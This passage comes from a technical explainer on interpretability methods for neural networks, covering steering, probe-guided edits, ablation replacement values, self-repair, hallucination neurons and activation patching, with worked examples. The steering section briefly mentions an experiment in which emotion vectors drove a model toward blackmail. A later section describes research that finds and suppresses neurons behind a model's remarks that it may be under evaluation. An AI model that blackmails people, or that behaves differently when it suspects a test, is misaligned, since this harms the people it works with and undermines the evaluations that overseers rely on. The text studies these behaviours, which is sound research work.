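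*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) describes a model that sees pairs of handwritten digits and learns only from their sums. Its training pairs are 0 and 6, 4 and 6, 2 and 8, and 4 and 8. If *c*₀ is the value that the network assigns to pictures of a 0, and so on, the training data require

*c*₀ + *c*₆ = 6
*c*₄ + *c*₆ = 10
*c*₂ + *c*₈ = 10
*c*₄ + *c*₈ = 12.

There are five unknowns and only four equations. For any number *t*, the values *c*₀ = *t*, *c*₂ = 2 + *t*, *c*₄ = 4 + *t*, *c*₆ = 6 − *t* and *c*₈ = 8 − *t* satisfy all of them. The intended solution is *t* = 0. With *t* = 5, the network reads the digits as follows:

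| Digit in the picture | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the model | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |

The model gets every digit wrong but every training sum right. Correcting both digits doesn't reveal the problem, because the second stage adds correctly and true digits give true sums, so the intervention score is zero. Correcting only one digit does reveal it. For a picture of 0 and 6, the model computes 5 + 1 = 6, and changing the 5 to the true value of 0 lowers the answer to 1. Testing a new pair also reveals the problem, since the model would give 12 as the sum of 0 and 2. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) similarly notes that shortcut concepts fail on digits outside the training set and on other operations, such as multiplication. The simplest check is to label a few digit pictures and compare the labels with the model's values.

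Even a partial correction sometimes fails to reveal an error. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) describes a driving model that systematically confuses pedestrians with red lights. Both require the car to stop, so the model always chooses the right action. Setting either value to "yes" by hand also correctly makes the car stop. Exposing the confusion requires inspecting the concept values on inputs where the two concepts differ.

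*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) proves that, in general, correct answers alone don't determine the correct concepts. More answer labels of the same kind may not help, but labels for new combinations can. In the digit example, adding a pair of 4s would require *c*₄ = 4 and force *t* to be zero. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) gives another small example, in which three assignments of digits satisfy all four training rules but only one is intended.

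### Editing ordinary models

Most models have no labelled variable for "French" or "plural", so the experimenter must first find something to set. One common method, steering, adds a direction *v* that supposedly represents the concept to a layer's activations *h*. The experimenter replaces *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. The direction may come from a probe, or from the difference between average activations on two kinds of text.

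A probe-guided edit instead changes the activations until a probe outputs a chosen value. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested six such methods on the language model BERT in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*. BERT had to choose between "lock" and "locks" in sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The edits were meant to change whether BERT represents the subject, "boy", as singular or plural, without changing its information about "keys".

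To check an edit, they trained *validation probes* that were not used to make it. One predicts the grammatical number of the subject and the other predicts that of the nearby noun. They trained both on sentences in which the two numbers were statistically independent, so that one noun's number could not serve as a proxy for the other's.

*Completeness* measures whether the edit has fully changed the target concept. Let *P̂* be the probabilities that the validation probe gives after the edit, and *P\** the intended ones, such as 100 percent plural. Then

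*C* = 1 − *δ*(*P̂*, *P\**),

where *δ* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after the edit, completeness is 0.9.

*Selectivity* measures whether the edit has left another concept alone. With *P* and *P̂* now standing for the probabilities for that other concept before and after the edit,

*S* = 1 − *δ*(*P̂*, *P*) / *m*,

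where *m* is the largest change that was possible from the starting point. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.6, then *δ* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75.

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, and one that destroys everything else may have perfect completeness. Canby and colleagues therefore combine the two in their harmonic mean, which they call *reliability*:

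*R* = 2*CS* / (*C* + *S*).

In the example, this is about 0.82. The table gives their results for BERT's last layer, with each method at the strength that gave it the highest reliability.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Moves activations across a linear probe's boundary | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Follows a nonlinear probe's gradient in one step | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
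| AutoAttack | Combines several gradient attacks on the probe | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Follows the gradient in several steps | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Erases directions that predict the concept | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erases a small subspace that predicts the concept | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Strengthening an edit beyond a certain point reduced selectivity without further improving reliability. No method was best everywhere. The gradient methods were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9 but less reliable in the last three.

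The two erasing methods may have low completeness scores partly because of how completeness is measured. A validation probe is trained only on activations from real sentences, and no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. The selectivity scores are probably too high, since they cover only one other concept. An edit that left the number of "keys" intact could still have changed tense, topic or other properties that weren't measured.

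An edit can also be complete by a probe's standard without changing what the model does. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, took 60 statements from a personality questionnaire and asked Llama-3-8B which of five traits each one described. For each trait, they picked the 30 percent of neurons that responded to it most selectively. They then raised the activations of the neurons for a target trait to near the top of their usual range and lowered those for the true trait to near the bottom.

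For some traits, a probe on layer 16 then predicted the target in over 80 percent of cases. Editing only layer 16 changed almost none of the model's answers to the target. Editing neurons throughout the model changed at most about half of them to the target, and the answers often changed to a third trait instead. The probe reads the edited layer directly, so its output is far easier to change than the model's answer. A report on such an edit should therefore give the change in the model's output alongside the change in any probe's output.

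### Control of the output and detection of the input

A strong change in output does not show what the component responds to. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) provide an unusually clear example in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, although they present it as an improved editing method. Their edit uses only the two words that the model is choosing between, without a probe, labelled concepts or any information about the subject of the sentence.

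A language model's last step scores each possible next word by taking a weighted sum of the final activations *h*, using that word's output weights. If *w*(are) and *w*(is) are the weights for "are" and "is", the score for "are" minus the score for "is" is the dot product of *h* with *d* = *w*(are) − *w*(is). Moving *h* a distance *ε* along *d* therefore raises this difference by *ε* times the length of *d*. If "is" leads by 3 points and *d* has length 2, any step longer than 1.5 puts "are" ahead of "is". A long enough step does this in every sentence, regardless of what the model has computed about the subject.

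This edit scores very well on the measures used by Canby and colleagues. On Wikipedia sentences with Llama-3-8B, it had a completeness of 0.94, a selectivity of 0.81 and a reliability of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for the best probe-guided method. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, its reliability was 0.89, and no other method exceeded 0.61. It was not the best method on every task. On one type of question-like sentence, it reached only 0.63 with Llama, compared with 0.96 for a gradient method.

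Khorasani and colleagues attribute the high scores to an edit that fits the model's own way of making predictions. But the validation probe reads the activations just before the verb, and plural subjects take plural verbs in grammatical sentences. A probe trained to detect a plural subject may therefore be detecting that the next word will be a plural verb. The edit could then score highly on completeness by changing the predicted verb, without changing anything that represents the subject. The same ambiguity affects the last-layer results for BERT.

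The problem is general because detection and steering depend on different layers. Whether a direction *v* is a detector depends on how the activation along it varies across inputs, which the earlier layers determine. The effect of steering depends on how the later layers respond to the added *αv*. Someone could rewire the earlier layers so that no input ever activated *v*, and adding it by hand could still change the output. Successful steering is therefore compatible with a component that detects the concept, a proxy for it, or nothing at all. The "hair" direction that Arad and colleagues found in Gemma is an actual case. The blackmail experiment with emotion vectors showed that they can drive behaviour, but the evidence that they track fear came from the dose test.

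An experiment by Espinosa Zarlenga shows that neurons trained only to control a classifier through concepts can do so well and still be mediocre detectors of those concepts. He trained an ordinary bird classifier without training any neuron to predict a concept. During training, however, he repeatedly overwrote 22 neurons with the true values of 22 concepts and penalised wrong answers. Afterwards, setting these neurons by hand improved the classifier's accuracy, just as in a concept bottleneck model. The neurons' own activity predicted the concepts with an average AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 in a model also trained on concept labels. He takes the 0.81, which is well above chance, as a sign that control encourages detection.

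Steering is thus a good test of the second half of a claim about a component, that the rest of the model responds to its value in the expected way. The test is more convincing if the experimenter uses values that occur on ordinary inputs, since a very large *α* can push the model into states it never normally reaches. Adding random vectors of the same length shows how much of the effect any disturbance of that size would produce.

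To test the first half, the experimenter has to vary the input. For the plural direction, a simple way is to compare past-tense sentences such as "The boy locked the door" and "The boys locked the door", which have different subjects but the same verb form. A direction that detects plural subjects should still distinguish these sentences just before the verb, while one that only prepares a plural verb should not.

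## Removing the component

Ablation removes a component's contribution, whereas steering adjusts it. The experimenter has to choose a replacement value, because the later layers process whatever numbers they receive and no value counts as blank. This choice can determine the result.

### What to put in its place

Researchers mostly use one of five replacements.

| Replacement | What it assumes | When it misleads |
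|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero is the component's neutral value | The component is rarely near zero on real inputs, or zero is its value for "concept absent" |
| Mean over a set of inputs | The average carries no information about the concept | The average lies between two typical values, or all the inputs contain the concept |
| Most common value | The component has one resting value | It has two, one with the concept and one without |
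| Value from another input | The other input is unrelated | The other input also contains the concept, or looks nothing like ordinary text |
| Optimised constant, the one that costs the model least | Any remaining damage comes from lost information | The test inputs all contain the concept, so one constant suits them all |

Suppose a French detector has an activation of 1 on French sentences and 0 on English ones, and the translator treats a sentence as French if the activation exceeds 0.5. An experimenter removes the detector and counts how many French sentences the translator now treats as English.

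- With zero, the answer is all of them, because zero happens to be the detector's value for English.
- With a value from a random sentence, it is half of them, if half of the available sentences are French.
- With the mean over French text, it is none, because that mean is 1. The most common value and the optimised constant are also 1 on French text.
- The mean over both languages is 0.5, which the detector never produces on a real sentence. A mean slightly above 0.5 would disturb no French sentences, and one slightly below would disturb them all.

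An ablation result therefore means little unless the report on it gives the replacement value and the text it came from.

Ahmad and colleagues put these replacements on a single scale. Take two inputs that differ only in the concept, with activations *a* on the input under test and *a′* on its partner, and let *m* be the midpoint between them. A replacement value *v* then has the dose

*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*) / (*a′* − *a*).

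At a dose of 1 the component keeps its value, at 0 the difference between the two inputs is gone, and at −1 the component has its partner's value. For the French detector above, zero ablation has a dose of −1 on French sentences, so it reverses the signal instead of removing it. If a detector's activation is 5 on French and 4 on English, zero ablation has a dose of −9 on French sentences and +9 on English ones, so it makes the signal for English nine times as strong.

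Removing a component can harm a model's performance both by losing information and by feeding the rest of the model unusual values. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama replaced the values of a random half of the attention neurons in several models. Mistral 7B, a language model, normally predicted the next token (word fragment) correctly 60 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 51 percent when each neuron was set to its most common value, 50 percent with its mean and 48 percent with zero, but to between 18 and 27 percent with values from other inputs. All of these replacements discard what the neurons computed about the current text, so the extra damage must come from the unusual values. However, the other inputs were random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text, and values from ordinary sentences might well have done less harm.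 In an image model, the most common value, the mean and zero gave about the same results.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Barez and colleagues give formulas for three properties that ablation can measure. Let *M* be the intact model's average performance on the behaviour in question, *M*(without) its performance after the component's removal, and *M*(only) its performance when the experimenter replaces everything except the component. Then

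necessity = 1 − *M*(without) / *M*

sufficiency = *M*(only) / *M*.

For specificity, let *d* be the change in average performance that the removal causes on the target behaviour, and *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on the changes on other behaviours chosen as controls:

specificity = |*d*| / (|*d*| + |*d*₁| + |*d*₂| + …).

Suppose a translation model gets 90 percent of French sentences right when intact, 9 percent without the component, and 18 percent with only the component. Removing the component lowers French accuracy by 81 percentage points, so necessity is 81/90 = 0.9. Sufficiency is 18/90 = 0.2. If the removal also lowers accuracy on German, the only control, by 9 percentage points, specificity is 81 / (81 + 9) = 0.9.

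A component can correctly detect French and still have low sufficiency, because identifying the language isn't enough to translate a sentence. Sufficiency is a more useful measure for circuits, which are supposed to carry out a whole task. But Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in behaviour.

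All three scores need a baseline for comparison. On a yes-or-no task, if removing a component reduces a model that is always right to guessing, the component's necessity is only 0.5, while a useless set of components has a sufficiency of 0.5. Specificity is a ratio, so a component gets a perfect score even if removing it lowers performance on French by only 0.1 points and affects nothing else. Barez and colleagues recommend also running the necessity and sufficiency tests on random components of the same size.

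### Why removal rarely exposes a proxy

Of the 500 French sentences in the original test set, 460 have accents. If one translator relies on a true French detector and another relies on an accent detector, setting each detector to its usual English value disturbs all 500 French sentences in the first translator and 460 (92 percent) in the second. The accent detector already had its English value on the 40 without accents, so only those 40 French sentences distinguish the two translators.

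The necessity score does not reflect even this difference. Suppose each translator gets a French sentence right exactly when it treats the sentence as French. Removing the detector then reduces the first translator's correct translations from 500 to 0 and the second's from 460 to 0. Both detectors have a necessity of 1, because the formula divides by the number of sentences the intact model translated correctly.

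Even if removing the component disrupts the model's output on only 92 percent of the French sentences, the component could still be a true detector of French, because the rest of the model may compensate for its loss on the others.

The crossed set of sentences solves most of this problem. On its 100 French sentences without accents, removing the true detector disturbs every translation, while removing the accent detector disturbs none. The 100 English sentences with accents are a second check because removing the accent detector should repair their translations.

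### When the rest of the model makes up for the loss

A component that a model uses constantly can still seem unnecessary when it is removed, because other components can take over its function. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) described an early case in GPT-2 small, a language model that can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads normally copy the right name to the output. When the researchers disabled these heads, other heads that had not been copying the name began to do so.

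Researchers measure such compensation by comparing two numbers. The *direct effect* is how much a component itself adds to the right answer's score, measured in logits. The *total effect* is how far that score falls when researchers remove the component. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an attention head that adds 0.5 logits. If removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

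*The Hydra Effect* measured this on 1,209 factual prompts in a model with 7 billion weights. When an attention layer in the middle of the network was removed, changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost score. The effect was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where compensation explained 92 percent of the variance in the later layers' changes. The model compensated even though its training had not randomly switched parts off, which had earlier been suggested as the reason models learn to compensate.

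Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text. Repair was common in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the score rose after the removal. They attribute roughly 30 percent of the repair to rescaling. Before computing its scores, a model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a large contribution usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. If the divisor shrinks by 2 percent, a score of 15 rises by about 0.3. For one head, this amplification occurred on all the words they examined with zero ablation, and on 91 percent when they replaced the head's output with values from other text.

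Most of the remaining repair may come from later components that were already opposing the removed one, rather than from backups that switch on. Suppose a component adds 1 logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Ahmad and colleagues tested this explanation by weakening a signal in steps. A backup that switches on would do nothing until the signal was nearly gone. Instead, 68 of the 81 later directions they studied responded roughly in proportion to the change in the signal, and 52 of those worked against it. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths also predicted the responses at strengths in between fairly well. Their evidence comes mainly from one True/False task, but Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found similar opposition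 in unaltered models. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added.

The amount of repair also depends on the model's size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, repeated the Mary-and-John task on six Pythia models trained on the same data. They compared the models at a point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits to the right name's lead over the wrong one. The model with 410 million weights repaired 0.55 logits, so the right name ended up slightly further ahead than before. The model with 12 billion weights repaired only 0.12. This is partly because other heads normally reduce the lead by 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model has less suppression to lift. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the removed heads were useless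 in the small model and important in the large one, although they had contributed the same amount to both.

Removing the suspected backups together measures their contribution better than removing them one at a time. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) studied an image classifier that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks. Removing all the blocks of one type lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the total drop from removing them one at a time.

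### When removal breaks something general

The opposite mistake is to credit a component with a specific job because removing it breaks something that the job requires. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) demonstrates this on a chip whose workings engineers fully understand. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip, which was the processor of an early Atari games console, and disabled each of its 3,510 transistors in turn to see whether the processor could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

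Disabling 1,565 of the transistors had no effect, and disabling 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 stopped one or two games, and some stopped only Donkey Kong. No transistor on the chip is specialised for a game, so it would be a mistake to call these "Donkey Kong transistors". The transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits, and one game may need an operation that the other two don't.

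By the formulas above, a transistor that stops only Donkey Kong has a necessity of 1 and, with the other two games as controls, a specificity of 1. Adding a fourth game that used the same operation would lower the specificity, so the score depends as much on the choice of controls as on the transistor. Jonas and Kording suggest that we would learn more from removal if the processor repeated a single operation. A similar test for a language component would use simple tasks, such as naming the language of a sentence, alongside full translation.

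Removal can also cause damage just because it disturbs a sensitive part of the network. To measure this, Kousar and Zia calculated how much mean ablation changes each number in a block's output, shuffled those changes and applied them in the new order. A change of (3, −1, 0), for example, might become (0, 3, −1), which is the same size but has different content. If the shuffled change does as much damage as the ablation, the damage from ablation is no evidence that the block's specific output mattered.

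In the smallest version of MambaVision, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and shuffled changes lowered it by almost exactly the same amount. In DeiT-Small, an image classifier without Mamba blocks, real removals lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones, so the method can detect when content matters. Removing individual MambaVision blocks had so little effect that there was less room for a difference. The method also works for a single neuron if the experimenter shuffles the list of numbers that the neuron adds to the residual stream.

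### The case of the hallucination neurons

Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that a very small share of a language model's neurons predicts and influences hallucination, the production of false answers. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested the claim on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They asked each question ten times, kept only questions that the model always or never got right, and trained a probe to tell the two groups apart, using a method that favours probes with few neurons. The probes used between 4 and 10 of Gemma's 348,160 neurons, depending on the questions and the run.

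The probes achieved an AUROC of 0.811 on trivia, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on questions from web searches. Cavus and colleagues then applied five diagnostics to the selected neurons.

| Diagnostic | Warning sign | Result for Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Does a selected neuron have a close match among the others? | More than about 30% correlate above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | 19 of 22 do |
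| Does resampled training data give the same neurons? | Average overlap below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Does a probe that spreads its weight over many neurons rank the same ones highest? | Less than 50% in common | 0 to 25% |
| Does suppressing the neurons do more than suppressing random ones from the same layers? | No numerical threshold | Accuracy on trivia fell by 2.4 points, compared with 1.4 for random neurons |
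| Do other datasets and models give the same neurons? | Overlap at or near zero | 0 to 0.29 between datasets, 0.23 with MedGemma |

Overlap means the number of neurons that two sets share, divided by the number in either set. The thresholds are rules of thumb, as Cavus and colleagues acknowledge. The first may be too easy to meet, since each neuron has almost 350,000 possible partners, and it would help to know how many randomly chosen neurons also have a close match. Still, the first three results together are good evidence that the probe picks somewhat arbitrarily from groups of similar neurons. One neuron in layer 16 appeared in both models and on two datasets, so it is a good candidate for a separate test.

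Cavus and colleagues conclude that the supposed hallucination neurons have a significant causal effect beyond that of random neurons. Their figures don't support this well. The significance tests compare suppressing the selected neurons with no intervention, not with suppressing random neurons. In Gemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by only one point more than suppressing random ones. In MedGemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy from 48.6 to 47.7 percent, while suppressing random ones had a larger effect, raising it to 50.4.

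Accuracy fell slightly both when Cavus and colleagues suppressed the neurons and when they doubled the neurons' activity. If these neurons promoted false answers, suppressing them should have raised accuracy. A drop in both cases is what one would expect from a general disturbance. They did not test whether the models' other abilities suffered, and they call this the most important next step. In their tests, a few neurons could still predict hallucination, but the evidence that these neurons cause it is weak.

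### Building a matched random control

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, built a more careful control. They looked for neurons that lead a model to remark in its written reasoning that it may be taking a test. The procedure has four steps:

1. Rank all neurons by how much their activation differs between such remarks and the rest of the same reasoning.
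2. Select the top 5,000 and count how many lie in each layer.
3. Set each selected neuron to its own mean over the reasoning without such remarks.
4. For the control, draw the same number of neurons from each layer at random, excluding the top 50,000, and set each of these to its own mean in the same way.

A mean over text without the concept is a sensible replacement here because it removes the average difference that led to the neuron's selection but keeps the neuron's usual contribution to other text. Excluding the top 50,000 keeps near-copies of the selected neurons out of the control, which matters because Cavus and colleagues found many close matches.

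Before the intervention, 13 to 52 percent of answers contained such a remark, depending on the model and the test. Afterwards, at most 1.4 percent did, while intervening on the random neurons had little effect. Accuracy on tests of general ability did not change, so broad damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop.

The control was even more useful in a second experiment with 30,000 neurons. Feng and colleagues used a probe for evaluation awareness on prompts the model had not yet begun to answer. Replacing the selected neurons lowered the probe's score by 1.98, but replacing random ones lowered it by 1.07. Without the control, they could have mistaken more than half of the drop for an effect specific to the selected neurons.

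This control matches the number and position of the neurons but not the size of the change. Neurons selected for their large differences will usually change more when set to their means, at least on text with the concept. A shuffled change like the one Kousar and Zia used would match the size as well.

### A minimum set of controls

An ablation that is meant to support a claim about a detector should include at least the following:

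- *Two replacement values.* One should be the mean over text without the concept. If the results disagree, report both.
- *Inputs that separate the concept from its proxies.* For the French detector, give the result for unaccented French and accented English separately, as counts of changed translations as well as a necessity score.
- *Matched random components.* Draw several sets with the same number of components from the same layers, and test the difference between the target and these sets directly.
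- *A shuffled change of the same size.* This shows how much damage any disturbance at that point would do.
- *Other abilities.* Include tasks that share simple operations with the target behaviour, and at least one test of general ability.
- *Joint removal.* Before calling a component unnecessary, measure its direct effect and remove it together with its suspected copies.

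## Swapping activations between inputs

Ablation can show that a model needs a component, but performance may fall in the same way regardless of what information the component carried. Activation patching is a more specific test because a hypothesis about what the component computes implies a particular new output for each swap.

### One swap, step by step

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. Suppose a researcher thinks that the network first computes *x* + *y* at a certain location and then adds *z*. The test has four steps:

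1. Run the network on the *source input*, (4, 5, 6), and store the activations at the location. If the hypothesis is right, they stand for 9.
2. Start a run on the *base input*, (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6.
3. When this run reaches the location, overwrite the activations there with the stored ones and let the remaining layers finish.
4. Compare the output with the prediction, 9 + 3 = 12.

A wrong output can also be informative. An output of 15 would suggest that the location already holds the full sum of the source input. An output of 6 would suggest that nothing later in the network uses the location. An output of 9 would fit a location that holds only *x* (4 + 2 + 3) or only *y* (1 + 5 + 3). Using (4, 7, 6) as the source input instead would distinguish these two cases, because the outputs would be 9 and 11 respectively.

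If the model's output after every swap is the source's *x* + *y* plus the base's *z*, the later layers don't use any information about *z* that a probe might find at the swapped location.

### Causal abstraction and interchange intervention accuracy

The two-step recipe for adding three numbers is an example of a *high-level causal model*, a small set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. To test it, the researcher pairs each variable with a component of the network. The high-level model is a *causal abstraction* of the network if swapping a variable's value always has the same effect on the output as swapping the activation of its paired component.

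*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) describes patching, ablation and steering as different ways of testing this kind of relation. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) notes that several versions of the idea exist and that researchers don't agree on when to use each.

Real networks rarely match a high-level model perfectly, so researchers measure how often the two agree. For a base input *b* and a source input *s*, let *H*(*b*, *s*) be the high-level model's output after the swap and *N*(*b*, *s*) the network's output. Interchange intervention accuracy is then

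IIA = (number of swaps with *N*(*b*, *s*) = *H*(*b*, *s*)) / (number of swaps).

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to work out by hand. A network should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two neurons,

*h*₁ = 0.45*x*₁ + 0.05*x*₂
*h*₂ = 0.05*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂,

and answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 for the input (1, 1), 0.5 for (1, 0), 0.55 for (0, 1) and 0 for (0, 0), so the network is always right. The hypothesis is that *h*₁ stands for *x*₁ and *h*₂ for *x*₂.

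Four possible inputs give 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and either neuron can be swapped in each pair, which makes 32 swaps. The hypothesis predicts "true" whenever *h*₁ comes from an input with *x*₁ = 1 and *h*₂ from an input with *x*₂ = 1. The table shows what the network does in these cases.

| | *h*₂ = 0.55, from (1, 1) | *h*₂ = 0.50, from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ = 0.50, from (1, 1) | 1.05, true | 1.00, false |
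| *h*₁ = 0.45, from (1, 0) | 1.00, false | 0.95, false |

Each combination occurs twice, once when the experimenter swaps *h*₁ and once when swapping *h*₂, so six outputs are wrong. In the 24 swaps where the hypothesis predicts "false", the network also outputs "false", so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25 percent.

This score is less impressive than it looks, because a network that always answered "false" would score 75 percent. The only two swaps that correctly give "true" have (1, 1) as both base and source, so they change nothing.

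The failures matter even though no single input produces those combinations of *h*₁ and *h*₂. Patching guarantees only that each copied activation occurs on some real input, not that the combination does. The hypothesis implies that *h*₂ stands for *x*₂ regardless of *x*₁, and the failures show that the small contribution from *x*₁ matters. After one training step on one of the failed swaps, all 32 swaps gave the predicted output. The network's answers on ordinary inputs did not change, so testing those alone could not have distinguished the network before the step from the network after it.

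### How an accent detector scores 90 percent

Suppose a translation model treats a sentence as French whenever its accent detector is active, and a researcher believes that this detector detects French. Every base input is an English sentence without accents. If the researcher is right, the model should treat the base sentence after the swap as being in the source sentence's language.

| Source sentence | Differs from the base in | Predicted treatment | Actual treatment | Match |
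|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, accents | Language and accents | French | French | Yes |
| French, no accents | Language only | French | English | No |
| English, accents | Accents only | English | French | No |
| English, no accents | Neither | English | English | Yes |

The accent detector passes every time when the sentences differ in both language and accents. It fails when they differ in only one. The swap changes the output if only the accents differ and has no effect if only the language differs, which is the reverse of what should happen.

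If 90 percent of the test pairs differ in both properties and 10 percent differ only in language, the accent detector has an IIA of 90 percent. Sources drawn at random from the original 1,000 sentences would give 95 percent, and sources drawn equally from all four rows would give 50 percent. The component is the same in each case, so the scores mainly reflect the choice of test pairs. A researcher should report the IIA for each row separately.

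Pairs for which the swap should change nothing also raise the score. A component whose output is never used passes on all of these pairs, so it scores 50 percent if the two inputs share a language in half of the pairs. A report should include this score as a baseline.

Researchers usually test only inputs that the model handles correctly, so as not to blame the hypothesis for the model's mistakes. This can hide a proxy. For example, a translator that relies entirely on accents gets all 50 awkward sentences in the original set wrong, and discarding them raises the accent detector's IIA to 100 percent. It therefore helps to check the discarded inputs first. If they include every French sentence without accents, that is good evidence that the translator relies on accents.

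### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

For some concepts, the experimenter can't find inputs that differ in only one property. For example, no city differs from Paris only in its language. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore keeps the swap the same and varies the question.

Suppose a researcher thinks that a certain subspace of Llama2-7B's activations holds a city's continent. The source input is "Tokyo is a large city". Copying the subspace into the run on "Paris is in the continent of" should change the answer from "Europe" to "Asia". Copying it into the run on "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The benchmark has a score for each requirement:

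- *Cause* is the share of questions about the intended attribute for which the answer changes to the source's value.
- *Iso*, short for isolation, is the share of questions about other attributes for which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes.

The overall score is the average of Cause and Iso. The table gives the results, in percent, for several methods of choosing what to swap, each at its best layer.

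| What the experimenter swaps | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder directions | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| A subspace trained for Cause | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| A subspace trained for both scores | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The fourth row is distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a subspace so that swapping it between inputs gives the predicted output. The last row is a multi-task version of DAS that also rewards keeping other answers unchanged.

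A swap that changed nothing would have an Iso of 100 percent on questions the model answers correctly, so its overall score, the average of Cause and Iso, would be at least 50. Swapping the whole activation or the sparse-autoencoder directions scored lower than this baseline, and swapping selected neurons scored about the same. The average can't distinguish a swap that changes nothing from one that changes every attribute, so it is important to report Cause and Iso separately.

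The Cause score alone would make ordinary DAS look better than it is. When Huang and colleagues swapped activations in the continent subspace that DAS had found, the time zone answer also changed 62 percent of the time. Multi-task training largely solved this problem but could not separate country from language or latitude from longitude. All five methods trained with labels had difficulty with the same pairs, which suggests that the model itself stores these attributes together. If so, calling a subspace a "language" detector rather than a "country" detector would be arbitrary.

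### Comparing methods for locating variables

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark for methods that locate variables inside language models. Its multiple-choice task shows how to choose input pairs that distinguish whether a component holds the position of the correct answer in the list or the letter the model is about to print.

Suppose the base question labels its options A, B, C and D, and the fourth is correct. If the source question uses the same letters and its second option is correct, the swap should produce "B" whether the component encodes the correct option's position or its letter. If the source question instead labels its options P, Q, R and S, the swap should produce "B" if the component encodes position and "Q" if it encodes the letter. Mueller and colleagues warn that simple ways of sampling question pairs can leave out those that distinguish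 position from letter.

One addition task tests whether models "carry the one". In the base input, 17 + 25, the units digits add up to more than 9, so the carry is 1. In the source input, 30 + 47, the carry is 0. Copying the carry from the source to the base should change the answer from 42 to 32.

The table gives IIA in percent, averaged over all layers, with the best layer in brackets. The answer-position results come from school-level science questions.

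| Method | Answer position, Gemma-2 2B | Answer position, Llama-3.1 8B | Carry, Gemma-2 2B | Carry, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 (88) | 74 (84) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (80) | 69 (82) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder directions | 54 (70) | 55 (67) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that DAS works best and that sparse-autoencoder directions are no better than single neurons. The second conclusion agrees with the RAVEL results. Sparse autoencoders may do no better partly because they reproduce the original activations only approximately, so the swap introduces errors. DAS has the advantage of being trained on the swaps themselves, but this training can also find subspaces that succeed for the wrong reason.

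DAS did slightly worse than selected neurons on Gemma's carry, which is an exception to the general ranking. None of the methods did well on the carry in either model. Their low IIA could mean either that the models don't use the carrying method people learn at school, or that they use it in a form these searches can't find.

### Causal scrubbing

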